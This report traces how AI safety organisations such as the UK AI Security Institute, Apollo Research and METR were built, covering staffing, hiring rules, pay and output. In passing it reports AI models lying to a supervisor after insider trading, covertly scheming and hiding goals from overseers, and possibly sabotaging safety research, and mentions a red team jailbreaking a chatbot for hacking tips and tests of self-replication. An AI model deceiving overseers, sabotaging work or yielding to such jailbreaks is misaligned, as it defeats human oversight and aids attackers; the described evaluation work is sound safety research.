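# How long it takes to build a working AI safety research organisation, and what it takes

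## What makes an AI safety research organisation work?

An AI safety research organisation studies what advanced AI systems can do, how they might cause serious harm, and how developers could prevent it. New ones appeared quickly between 2023 and 2025 as charities, teams inside AI companies and government institutes. Their records offer evidence on how long such an organisation takes to build and which parts of the process money can speed up.

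Much of the work is evaluation, meaning structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can help somebody break into a computer network or whether it deceives the people supervising it. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a US nonprofit, started by measuring what AI agents can do on a computer by themselves. More recently it has also studied whether agents might act in ways no human intended, and whether anybody would catch them. Other researchers look for ways to make models safe. Most organisations also give advice. For 2024, Apollo Research's *About Apollo* lists a pre-release test of OpenAI's o1 model and meetings with policymakers at the EU AI Office and in the US Congress.

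### Nonprofits, company teams and government institutes

An independent nonprofit has the most freedom to publish bad news, but it depends on others for nearly everything else. METR relies mainly on donations. It turns down money from AI companies and from employees of the leading ones, but uses large amounts of free model time that the companies provide. Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in 2026 to work on the theory of making AI safe, considered joining a company instead. It gave "We might need to yell" as one of its reasons for staying outside.

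A company team has the models and the computers from its first day. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* makes this point itself: independent researchers often struggle to do work that needs the most capable models and a lot of computing power. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Reflections on AISI*, is more specific. Research that needs full-scale training runs, or full access to a leading model's internals, goes most smoothly inside a company. When he left Google DeepMind for the British government he thought this was the bulk of the safety research he would have wanted to do. He now calls that "a bad take", because company teams settle on a fairly narrow range of strategies and somebody should be trying the others. (He was about to start Resolution when he wrote this, so he had a stake in the conclusion.)

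The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has the longest record of any government AI safety institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it three jobs: to test advanced models, to do basic safety research, and to pass information between companies, governments and the public. It is not a regulator, does not certify models as safe, and takes no responsibility for decisions to release them. Its special advantage is access to secret knowledge that only governments hold, which is needed for tests that bear on national security.

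The three kinds of organisation overlap. In 2026, Apollo Research became a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. UK AISI helps fund METR and also runs a grant programme for outside researchers. When it announced the first 60 recipients, it put the programme at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, so a company's money reaches independent researchers through a government institute.

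### Existing is not the same as functioning

An organisation can have a budget and staff and still do little that outsiders can use. The US government's testing centre, CAISSI, was in roughly this state in late 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives its budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been filling in. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and by August Congress was asking why. Its staff may well still be testing models for officials, but nobody outside government can check that work or act on it.

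Resolution went in the opposite order, securing its money before hiring most of its staff. According to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, six weeks passed between the first conversation with the funder and the confirmed grant. At launch it had named a founding team of seven, with more researchers to follow, and aimed to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Of the grant, $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes another grant that was approved in 12 days, but warns that "Organizations need calendar time to expand, hire, and make plans".

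From here on, a functioning organisation means one that repeatedly produces research or tests that outsiders use in decisions, and that can survive the loss of one leader or funder. Use in decisions is a modest requirement, which AISI meets if a developer changes a safeguard after reading a test result, even though AISI has no say over the release. The survival requirement is stricter and will seem unfair to some good teams. A group that does two years of excellent work and then dissolves has done something valuable, and its members take their skills elsewhere, but it has not built an institution that a government or company can rely on when planning.

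Six dated milestones allow comparison between cases:

1. Launch: the founders, the company or the government publish a dated announcement.
2. First full-time researchers: staff pages and researchers' own posts give start dates, which can trail the job news by months (Irving left DeepMind for AISI in December 2023 and started in April 2024).
3. First public output: the first paper, test result or tool has a publication date.
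4. First access to an unreleased model: the developer or the tester reports the test, often when the model comes out.
5. Repeated output: a dated publication list shows it, and the one kept by UK AISI has entries for every month but two between February 2025 and June 2026.
6. Survival of a shock: after a leader, funder or host drops out on a known date, staff lists and publications either carry on or stop.

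Some of these dates are less reliable than they look. A first output can be a blog post or a year's work, and a tester under a confidentiality agreement may have had access long before anyone mentions it. A publication list also doesn't show whether anyone used the publications, which requires separate evidence, such as a developer's release report that cites the test.

### The ingredients

Founders and funders repeatedly mention the same nine ingredients. The table sorts them by how an organisation gets them. "Bought" ingredients can be acquired with money within months. "Borrowed" ones are controlled by somebody else, who can take them back. "Accumulated" ones come only from time and work inside the organisation. These are guesses to test against the cases, so each comes with a result that would count against it.

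| Ingredient | Hypothesis | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Bought | Well-funded teams with posts still empty after a year |
| Research leads | Accumulated; hiring one takes them from another team | Newcomers who direct good research within months |
| Managers and operations staff | Bought, or borrowed from a host organisation | Funded founders still doing the payroll in year two |
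| Research agenda | Borrowed at first, then accumulated | Teams that buy in an agenda and never need their own |
| Computing power | Bought, or borrowed from a government or company | Projects that stall for lack of machines despite ample money |
| Model access | Borrowed | Testers with a right to access that no developer can withdraw |
| Legal form | Borrowed from a host, later bought | Groups that lose a year or more to registration |
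| Money | Borrowed, since donors and ministers can stop | Organisations that live on their own reserves or earnings |
| Reputation | Accumulated, though founders can lend theirs | Unknown founders whose first results governments act on |

The most disputed requirement is research leads, the experienced people who choose problems and supervise others. Resolution thinks the shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams is one of the things stopping funders from spending their money. It admits that it may worsen the shortage by recruiting the same people, and it does not plan to take on beginners who need a lot of mentoring. In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Marius Hobbhahn (2023) held nearly the opposite view. He thought many people he knew could run an agenda for three to ten others, despite having no experience of leading research. He expected them to make mistakes and grow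 into the job, and thought they could replicate or extend other people's work in the meantime.

Hobbhahn had just founded Apollo Research when he wrote his piece, and he called the piece biased. Apollo's later record supports his view, but it is only one case. Apollo also took longer to build than its launch date suggests. In Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), Hobbhahn recalls that he worked out the agenda and found his first colleagues at MATS, a training fellowship where newcomers do supervised safety research. Someone else paid for the months he spent on this.

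People also disagree about managers. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd (2025) reports that applications to MATS, which he helps run, were growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of researchers it placed in work grew only 1.25-fold. He blames the gap on a shortage of founders and training programmes. A commenter replied that large existing organisations can absorb many people, and that the best organisations had founders who thought and wrote about the research problems themselves. If the commenter is right, a good general manager is not enough and this row of the table is too optimistic.

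Operations roles look easier to fill. Hobbhahn feared a shortage of operations staff before he started Apollo, but he found plenty of candidates. But *What new AI safety orgs get wrong about operations in year one* warns that researcher-founders put off boards, compliance and basic policies until a funder or a conflict forces them to act. The warning is plausible but unproven in AI safety, because it draws on 12 years' experience in other sectors and little in this one.

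### Why ten good researchers are not yet a team of ten

The table leaves out whatever makes the ingredients work together. Economists call part of this "organization capital". *Organization Capital* (Prescott and Visscher, 1980) treats a firm as a store of information about who is good at which task, who works well with whom, and what skills the staff have picked up on the job. A firm produces this information through its ordinary work, so a new firm has none.

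Suppose an institute hires ten good researchers. Some are suited to painstaking work, such as building a set of tests and checking every item, and the others to loosely defined work, such as deciding what is worth testing. Nobody, including the researchers themselves, knows who is suited to which. If the director assigns each person by coin toss, on average five of the ten will get the wrong kind of work.

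QuantEcon's *Organization Capital*, a lecture that restates the theory, shows how the director learns. Each person has an aptitude θ, which varies around zero. People with a positive θ suit the painstaking work, and the rest suit the loose kind. After each supervised project the director sees a mark equal to θ plus random noise. If aptitudes vary as much as the noise does, the best estimate of θ after n projects is the sum of the marks divided by n + 1. The director assigns jobs by the sign of that estimate. The share of people in the wrong job is then arccos(√(n/(n+1))) divided by 180°, which is a half with no projects, a quarter after one, a sixth after three and about a tenth after ten.

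One project reduces the number of misplaced researchers from five to two or three, and reducing it to one takes about ten projects, or two and a half years at three months each. These figures are only illustrative, because a real supervisor also learns things between projects and nobody has fitted this model to AI safety teams. It is believable, though, that early observations help a great deal and that the last mistakes take a long time to correct. A team that keeps doubling gets fewer observations of each person before it has to place them.

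That covers only individuals, and the director also has to learn how well people work in pairs. Ten people make 45 possible pairs, but the director can try out only five at a time. If a pair splits up, what the director knew about it is of little use. Training also takes time, because experienced staff get less of their own work done in a month when they teach newcomers.

This knowledge also does not move easily between employers. QuantEcon's examples include knowing whom to ask when something breaks. Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou (2009), in *Organization Capital and the Cross-Section*, add that staff hold part of it, so a firm's owners can never wholly own it. For research organisations, this report uses the term "organisational capital" slightly more broadly, to mean what an organisation knows and can do beyond its individual members: its routines, working relationships, reputation, and shared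 judgement of which results to trust.

One partial way round the problem is to hire people who already work together. Resolution drew its founders from two existing groups, AISI's alignment team and a nonprofit called Timaeus, and cited their experience of working together as a main reason for joining forces. That probably saved Resolution a good deal of time but weakened AISI somewhat.

### How far to trust the evidence

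The cases are few and not independent of one another. Irving is part of the history of a company, a government institute and a nonprofit. Coefficient Giving funds both Resolution and MATS, where Apollo took shape. An apparent general rule could easily reflect only one funder's taste or one programme's good luck.

Most of the accounts also come from the organisations themselves. Apollo's history of itself is a list of successes. Andrew Draganov and Erin Robertson are more careful in *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* (2026). Their London team reached eight people in about four months inside an existing charity, Arcadia Impact, and they decline to claim that its culture is good because the team is so new. Bergal, who makes grants at Coefficient Giving, says she cherry-picked her testimonials. She also warns that her team's 2023 survey of 329 people may be skewed, partly because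 the respondents knew who was asking. The dates in such documents are fairly reliable because other people can check them, but the explanations of why things went well deserve less trust.

Resolution notes that AI coding agents have been good enough to automate experiments since about late 2025, so an organisation starting in 2026 can probably get somewhat more done in its first year than one that started in 2023.

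The worst gap in the evidence is failed attempts. Hobbhahn advised would-be founders to try working together for half a year, in a group of two to five, and to disband if it did not work out. This is sensible advice for the founders, but a group that disbands will probably never have a website, let alone publish an account of what went wrong. The known times from launch to first useful result therefore come from organisations that survived, and a new founder should expect to take longer.

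## How did the UK government assemble a research team within a year?

In June 2023 the British government's science department employed one researcher with experience of frontier models. Eleven months later it had more than 30 technical researchers, and they had tested an unreleased model. The team, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), is a good example of what a government can build quickly with money and the prime minister's support. It has changed its name several times (it was the Frontier AI Taskforce from September 2023, the AI Safety Institute from that November and the AI Security Institute from February 2025), but it has been the same organisation throughout.

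### From one researcher to more than thirty

The only researcher was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD in April to join the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), a department of about 1,500 civil servants. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, arrived in June to chair the new taskforce. He decided to track its growth by adding up the years its researchers had spent working on frontier AI, starting with Rajkumar's three.

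The team had over 50 years of combined experience by 7 September, 11 weeks after the start, according to a progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Some recruits came from Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and others from small American safety groups such as Redwood Research. By 30 October, the total was 150 years, according to a second update (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Two days later, the team opened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park with short demonstrations of four kinds of risk: misuse, harm to society, loss of human control, and unpredictable progress.

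Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, reported 23 technical researchers on 5 February, with 168 years of experience between them. They had begun testing models before release, and he wanted a team of 50 to 60 by the end of the year. In May, the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) put the number at over 30 but no longer gave a figure for years of experience. By then AISI had published its first technical work, a blog post on tests of publicly available models, and released Inspect, its testing software.

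| Date | Technical researchers | Combined years of experience | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 | Hogarth arrives as chair |
| 7 September 2023 | Not given | Over 50 | A director and the first outside partners |
| 30 October 2023 | Not given | 150 | Demonstrations ready for the summit |
| 5 February 2024 | 23 | 168 | Testing of unreleased models under way |
| May 2024 | Over 30 | Not given | First technical publication |
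| June 2026 | Over 100 | Not given | About 200 staff in all |

AISI reached the early milestones in an unusual order. It was testing unreleased models within eight months of its launch but took 11 months to publish any technical results. A new charity would normally have to publish good work before a company gave it access to an unreleased model. AISI got access sooner because the prime minister had already asked the companies for it.

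The February target looks slightly optimistic. To have 50 to 60 researchers by December, AISI had to add between two and a half and three and a half a month, but from February to May it added a little over two a month. *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung's November 2024 review of its progress, gave no headcount. Earlier and later figures suggest AISI had about 50 researchers at the end of that year, so it probably either just reached the bottom of its target range or reached it a few months late. Either would be a respectable result for a government recruitment target.

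### What the years of experience measured

The merit of Hogarth's measure is that inexperienced recruits barely raise it. A minister could have hired 30 new graduates by the autumn to show progress, but they would have added little to the total because they knew little about frontier AI.

The researchers' combined years of frontier experience are a poor guide to most aspects of the team's capacity. The progress reports do not define frontier experience, list the people counted, or explain whether a professor who comes in two days a week counts in full. Adding the years together also treats one person with 15 years as equal to five people with three, although the five can run more tests. Nor does the total measure whether these people could work together, which is much of what a new organisation has to learn. When the total rose from 50 years to 150, Hogarth wrote that the Taskforce had tripled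 the capacity of its research team, but the figures only measure the researchers' past experience.

A minister told MPs that same autumn that the department had 14 researchers in the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. The answer is undated, but the team used that name only between early September and early November 2023. If the figure is from late October, the researchers averaged nearly 11 years of experience each, compared with about seven for the February 2024 team, and Hogarth was probably counting people the minister left out, such as part-timers and secondees (staff on loan from another employer). If it is from early September, the average was under four years and there is no discrepancy to explain.

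Nobody has published a breakdown of the 150 years, but the progress reports do name the most prominent arrivals:

- Yarin Gal became research director and kept his post as an associate professor at Oxford.
- David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, came to help plan the research before the summit. He returned to academia after about six months.
- Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang came on secondment from the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit they had founded.
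- Rumman Chowdhury, who ran another nonprofit, Humane Intelligence, joined in October. By February she and AISI had agreed to find other ways of working together.
- Jade Leung left OpenAI for AISI in October and later became its chief technology officer.

Of these six, only Leung clearly took a full-time job and stayed in it. She held the technology post until September 2026, when she stepped back for personal reasons and became vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). If the six averaged ten years of experience and Hogarth counted all of them, they made up 60 of the 150 years in his total. But they don't represent the rest of the team, because progress reports name the well-known people and mostly leave out the engineers who stayed and built the tests.

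After the summit, the total rose by only 18 years between November and January, partly because Krueger and Chowdhury left. If each took about ten years off the total, new arrivals must have added nearly 40. AISI had also run out of people who could come at short notice for a few months, and the next senior recruits took longer to arrive. Irving, whom Hogarth announced as a research director in February, did not start until April.

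AISI seems to have grown at roughly the same pace for most of its life. It added about three technical researchers a month from June 2023 to February 2024, a little over two a month from then until May, and nearly three a month over the following two years. The later headcounts are minimums ("over 30", "over 100"), so the true pace may have been somewhat faster. AISI's first few months were impressive in large part because famous people could lend it their time and because it started with only one researcher.

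### What the prime minister's backing bought

AISI began with a conversation between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak told The New York Times that the pace of development had surprised even the company heads (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026). In the month Hogarth started, the companies promised the new team early access to their models.

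Sunak's support also gave Hogarth unusual standing inside government, since he reported jointly to the prime minister and the science secretary. But the Taskforce was still part of DSIT, whose most senior official answered for its spending, and the usual Treasury controls and conflict-of-interest policy applied. Hogarth had been an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining, so he missed the company's later rise in value from about $4 billion to perhaps $900 billion.

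Hogarth knew AI and start-ups but not Whitehall, and in September 2023 he wrote that he was still learning to speak "civil service". Sunak released Oliver Ilott from a senior post in his private office to work alongside Hogarth as the Taskforce's director. Ilott had run the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team in the first year of the pandemic and was known for building good teams. Hogarth credited him with "General Groves" energy, after the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, and wrote that building the team of civil servants had mattered as much as building the technical team.

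Experienced officials also helped AISI succeed. They get less attention than the researchers, but other organisations may find their contribution harder to copy. A new charity can hire an operations manager, but it cannot borrow someone who already knows which official has to approve each decision, and it has no government department to support it. In February 2024, when AISI had 23 technical researchers, Bhatti told Parliament that AISI and the department's AI policy directorate had roughly 200 officials between them (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

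The arrangement has outlasted the two men's original jobs. Ilott now runs the department's work on emerging technology and AI, and Hogarth is still chair. The AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, a job advert from June 2026, describes the director and the chief research officer as equal co-leaders. The chief research officer is responsible for the science, and the director is responsible for policy, national security and operations.

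The AI Security Institute (AISI) had far more money than it could have spent on researchers in its first year, so funding did not limit recruitment. Its *Careers* page lists £100 million of initial funding, with commitments to more on a similar scale. Thirty people at £145,000, the top of its later pay range for most staff, would cost about £4.4 million a year before pensions and taxes. The money probably helped indirectly, by paying for outside work and by persuading people with good jobs elsewhere that the team would still exist in two years.

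Outside partners did much of the early work. ARC Evals, which later became METR, already knew how to test whether a model could copy itself and operate without human help. Trail of Bits, a security company, worked on cyber risks. AISI had 11 such partners by the end of October 2023 and over 20 by February 2024, nearly one for every technical researcher. It could therefore start with other people's methods and develop its own later, which matches the guess in the opening section's table about new organisations. The boundary between AISI and its partners was sometimes unclear. In October, for example, Hogarth credited hundreds of conference papers to the research team and the partners together.

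The summit gave the team a fixed deadline. The first progress report appeared eight weeks beforehand, and Hogarth used the summit date to appeal for more experts and partner organisations. A fixed deadline makes it easier to ask a professor for six months of their time, because the commitment has an obvious end. It seems to have helped less with permanent recruitment, which continued at much the same pace after the summit.

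AISI gained all of these advantages within a few months of each other, so it is impossible to tell from its history how the team would have done if one had been missing. The prime minister's backing seems the most important, if only because it led to several of the others.

### How AISI hires inside the civil service

The October 2023 report said the Taskforce's hardest challenge had been persuading leading researchers to join the government. Pay, the prestige of the big AI companies and the normal hiring process all made this difficult. People in this field expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

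The Commission regulates civil service recruitment, and the arrangement it reached with AISI works as follows:

1. By default, a civil service job goes to the best candidate after a fair and open competition.
2. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act allows the Commission to exempt an appointment from competition if the needs of the civil service justify it. Departments use this to get specialist skills for a fixed period.
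3. In 2024 DSIT made its case for exemptions. It argued that AISI had to work at speed towards an urgent goal, and that the necessary AI skills did not exist elsewhere in government.
4. The Commission then tried out something new, which it called Class Approvals. These let AISI hire a small number of people without open competition, provided that the type of role and the way it assessed candidates stayed within agreed limits. Candidates still had to pass several technical and behavioural interviews.
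5. AISI reported back on how it used the approvals, and the Commission monitored whether it kept to the conditions. Once satisfied, the Commission raised the number of exemptions that DSIT could use.
6. The Commission has since offered the same approach to other organisations.

As a safeguard, the Commission publishes every exemption it approves at Pay Band 2 (director level) or above, so an ordinary researcher's appointment will not be published.

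This is a sensible piece of regulation. It let AISI hire faster in return for giving the regulator evidence that it was not favouring friends. The Commission does not say how many people were hired or how long each appointment took, so it is unclear how much faster hiring became. Its account also comes from two parties who were pleased with the arrangement, and it quotes praise from the Commission's chief executive and from Leung at AISI.

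Class Approvals cannot explain AISI's rapid early growth either, because they came too late. In 2023 the Taskforce invited researchers to fill in an expression-of-interest form, and Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* describes two engineering vacancies the Taskforce posted on LinkedIn. In a January 2024 notice, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory directed applicants for AISI research scientist and engineer jobs to the ordinary Civil Service Jobs website. The approvals came in the next stage, when AISI had used up its easiest contacts and needed a hiring route it could reuse.

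Research Professional News reported in May 2024 that a committee of MPs had praised AISI's "impressive and growing" team and asked the next government to keep empowering it to recruit the staff it needed.

The drawback of the exemptions is that people on fixed terms eventually leave and take what they have learned with them. AISI tries to limit this by asking for a commitment. Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, an advert for a post at AISI, specifies at least four days a week for at least 24 months. AISI had become stricter with ordinary researchers than it was with the prominent ones it recruited in 2023. It remained more flexible about senior posts. In a 2025 advert for a research director, the AI Safety Institute asked for only 12 months and raised the possibility of a secondment.

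### Pay

AISI adds a technical allowance to a civil service base salary, so its technical staff earn far more than most civil servants, though far less than they could at an AI company. The research director advert gives a general range of £105,000 to £145,000 for senior technical staff, and allows for higher pay in that job. The New York Times reports a ceiling of £145,000, about $195,000, for everyone except senior leaders.

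As a result, a deputy director at the AI Security Institute (AISI) can earn less than every workstream lead they manage. AISI's *Workstream Lead*, a 2026 advert for someone to run a research team, offers £125,000 to £135,000. The workstream lead reports to a deputy director, and AISI's *Deputy Director Research Unit (Artificial Intelligence)* lists that post at £81,000 to £117,800. Few departments would accept this, and it shows how far AISI has departed from the usual hierarchy to recruit researchers.

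AISI still relies on people accepting a large pay cut. Many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages, and some describe their time there as a "tour of duty". Hogarth said in 2023 that the team could compete on mission, though not on pay, and its steady growth since then suggests he was broadly right. But people on a tour of duty eventually leave, so AISI has to keep hiring replacements as well as additional staff.

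### Obstacles that remain

Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at AISI, lists several obstacles in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Security clearance takes a long time, and experts who have not lived in Britain for long may be unable to share what they know in classified meetings. Rigid promotion rules frustrate staff. Wallich also thinks that name-blind recruitment and standard interview panels, though well meant, can make it harder to spot rare technical talent.

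Name-blind recruitment hides a candidate's identity to prevent bias, but in a small research field the best evidence about a candidate is often a paper with their name on it. A general panel may also not know whether the paper is any good. AISI has partly addressed these problems by usually giving technical applicants a technical interview and a take-home coding test, plus two to four further interviews.

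Clearance and nationality rules are harder to get round. AISI can employ people of nearly any nationality in many technical roles, and an American, Xander Davies, leads its red team, which attacks AI models to find weaknesses in their safeguards. But the advert for workstream leads requires security clearance, offers no visa sponsorship and leaves Americans off its list of eligible nationalities. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so this excludes many of the few people who have run such teams before. The advert also describes a conventional civil service selection process, with written criteria and a panel, so Class Approvals have not replaced that process.

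Wallich now manages programmes at the Constellation Institute, a nonprofit that trains AI safety researchers, so he has some professional interest in the view that governments need more of them. But his complaints are specific and fit the requirements in the adverts.

### Size, money and output in 2026

AISI had approximately 200 staff in 2026, over 100 of them technical, according to the director advert. The New York Times's figure of roughly 100 employees, published in May 2026, a few weeks before the advert, is almost certainly the number of technical staff. AISI's Research Unit alone has around 120 researchers, engineers and programme managers. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech by the AI minister that October (Narayan, 2026), also refers to over a hundred technical experts.

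The total is less certain, because the AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, another 2026 advert, gives around 250. The adverts may count contractors or secondees differently, or date from different months. A reasonable estimate is 100 to 120 technical staff out of 200 to 250. AISI therefore employs roughly one other person in policy, operations, security or management for every researcher. A founder who budgets only for researchers may underestimate the staff needed, although a charity has fewer officials and ministers to deal with than a government body does.

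The AI Security Institute's *About* page puts its funding at £66 million a year. Even if all 100 technical staff earned £145,000, their salaries would take up less than a quarter of that. The New York Times reports £360 million in total government backing, equal to more than five years' funding at the current rate. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* announced another £120 million, without specifying the period it would cover.

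AISI's output has grown along with its staff. It evaluated 16 models in its first year as an institute, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on work with more than 30 systems over two years. AISI has also become quick to publish. It released its test results for Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced the model in April 2026, and security experts cited them widely. That spring AISI also published a cyber evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a study of whether AI models would sabotage safety research. More recently it compared the hacking abilities of models that anyone can download with those of the leading closed models. It found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

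Davies's team broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got it to give hacking tips. The team passes findings like these to the developers, who try to fix the problem and report back. Outsiders can check only some of AISI's research, because AISI shares a lot of it only with companies and government agencies.

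## How long did new nonprofits take to produce work that others relied on?

AISI got early access to unreleased models because a prime minister asked for it. Few new nonprofits have that kind of political support, so the early years of other nonprofits are a better guide for most founders. Apollo Research, which looks for AI systems that deceive their users, produced its first widely noticed result five months after its launch. METR, which measures what AI agents can do on their own, published its first tests about nine months after it began. Both took roughly two years to start testing new models routinely.

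### Apollo Research

Apollo Research went public at the end of May 2023 with some starter funding and a team of eight. It called this an unusually large team to start with, but expected it to work because many of the eight had already worked together and all of them agreed on a fairly concrete plan. Half of the plan was interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model, and the other half was testing models' behaviour for deception.

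Apollo produced its first result for the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Its researchers had GPT-4 play a stock trader at an imaginary firm, put it under pressure to make money, and gave it an illegal insider tip. The model often traded on the tip and then gave its manager a false reason for the trade. Apollo's review of its first year (Apollo Research, 2024) reports that the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio cited the result in a statement for a US Senate forum, and that Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, referred to it in a speech.

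These people used the demonstration as an example in an argument, which is a weaker kind of reliance than basing a decision on it. It was also fairly easy to produce, because anybody could pay to use GPT-4 and Apollo only had to show that such behaviour can happen. The first customers with decisions to make came over the following months. AISI hired Apollo to build tests for deception, and OpenAI had it look for weaknesses in a then-unreleased service that lets customers train models further on their own data.

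Apollo Research grew from 7 to 15 full-time staff in about eight months. It reported that new people could usually contribute within a week or two, helped by processes it had set up in advance. Its *18-month update* (2024) reports five more hires in the second half of 2024, which would make about 20 staff if nobody left.

That update also covers Apollo's best-known work, its tests of OpenAI's o1 model before release. Apollo published the results in December 2024, alongside OpenAI's safety report on the model. It found that several leading models could scheme, meaning that they covertly pursued a goal and hid this from the people in charge. Until then, a developer could have argued that its model was safe because it was unable to scheme. Apollo had been building tests to support that argument. It concluded that the argument no longer held in general, and advised developers to monitor the written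 reasoning of their most capable models instead.

Apollo Research has not said when it gained access to o1, so that milestone took at most 18 months. The work became routine during 2025, when Apollo ran evaluations for all the major AI companies. At the end of that year, it advertised for an engineer to run a new round of tests every couple of weeks.

Apollo then became a for-profit company in January 2026, and it now sells Watcher, a tool that monitors AI coding agents. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) reports that evaluations have dropped to second research priority, behind a "Science of Scheming", the study of how and when scheming arises in training. Apollo argues that tests of today's models cannot show what the next generation will do. The update describes three areas of work and does not include interpretability, although 17 months earlier Apollo had hoped to become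 a leading centre for it outside the AI companies.

Three years after its launch, Apollo had made one half of its original plan a lower priority and apparently given up the other, but this doesn't look like failure. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, Hobbhahn (2026) describes giving evidence to a Senate subcommittee that September, and in November Apollo arranged to place six of its people inside OpenAI. Its people, software and relationships with the companies seem to have lasted better than its agenda, so the research plan would have been a poor main basis for a funder's judgement of Apollo in 2023.

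### METR's first two years

METR began as ARC Evals, a project Beth Barnes started inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit that Paul Christiano ran. It had no launch day, but METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its announcements, calls 2023 its first full year of operation, so it must have begun in 2022.

On an early home page, ARC Evals described itself as a small team of employees and contractors that had not yet completed an evaluation it considered authoritative. Yet it was already working with both OpenAI and Anthropic. The project had no results of its own to show, so the most likely explanation is that the companies knew its people and trusted their reputations. Barnes and Christiano had both worked at OpenAI, and Holden Karnofsky, who advised the project, had sat on OpenAI's board.

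The early tests asked whether a model could survive without human help, by getting hold of money and computers and using them to run more copies of itself. A test went roughly like this:

1. The researchers gave the model a task, such as installing another AI model on a server, and explained the tools it could use.
2. The model reasoned in writing and proposed its next action.
3. If the action was safe and legal, the researchers carried it out and returned the result. If it could do harm, they simulated the result. When the model tried to email a stranger, for example, a researcher intercepted the message and wrote the reply.
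4. They looked for places where the model got stuck, made simple changes to its instructions and tried again.

METR's *Research* dates the first public account of the organisation's tests of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude to 17 March 2023. The models failed at fairly basic steps. This was useful to know, but the team warned that its tests were not yet robust, partly because it had not trained the models further to fix their weaknesses. A model that fails a weak test may still be dangerous. METR therefore had access to models and a publication within its first year, but not yet a method that could support much confidence.

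METR's first widely used product was a policy idea. In September 2023 the team argued for responsible scaling policies, in which a company commits in advance to the safeguards it will need once its models reach certain abilities. By February 2025 METR could list eight companies with published safety policies of broadly this sort, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. It is hard to say how much of this was due to METR, because governments were also pressing for such policies. But the team published the proposal little more than a year after the project started, and did not need a laboratory to produce it. The proposal also created work for METR, because someone has to measure the abilities these policies refer to.

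The team left ARC and became METR on 4 December 2023, 11 weeks after announcing the plan. In April 2024, Emma Abele took over as executive director and Barnes became head of research. Neither change seems to have interrupted the work. METR's *Sitemap* for 2024 lists a common format for test tasks, guidance on getting the best performance out of a model, and evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. By autumn 2024, a little over two years after the team began, it was producing tests regularly.

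### Why the time-horizon study took nearly three years

METR is best known for a graph in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The paper rates AI models by the length of the tasks they can do, measured by the time a skilled human needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

To find it, they gave each model the same tasks about eight times each, and fitted a curve to the results:

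p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time that humans take, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. σ turns any number into a probability, and turns zero into one half, so a task with t equal to h has a 50% chance of success. Equivalently, the odds of success are h/t raised to the power β. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. An 80% chance is odds of four to one, and 59 divided by 15 is also about four, so β is close to 1 for this model. Its odds on a two-hour task were therefore about one to two, a chance of roughly a third.

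The horizons doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, across releases from 2019 to 2025, with an error range of 171 to 249 days.

The calculation would fit on a laptop. Most of the effort went into what lay behind it:

- **Tasks.** The study used 170. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks lasting from a minute to about 30 hours, and seven were day-long research engineering problems from another METR project, RE-Bench. Only the 66 shortest, which take people less than a minute, were new.
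- **Human baselines.** These are timed attempts by people, and METR used over 800 of them, totalling 2,529 hours. One person would need more than a year of full-time work to do that. The people had about five years' experience on average. METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating on the HCAST tasks and paid bonuses for success and speed, but many attempts still failed. HCAST yielded 286 usable results from around 460 attempts.
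- **Software.** On the HCAST tasks, people and AI agents worked in the same environment, a platform called Vivaria that METR had built. Kwa and colleagues could also reuse the programs that let models act as agents, because METR had already evaluated most of the models.

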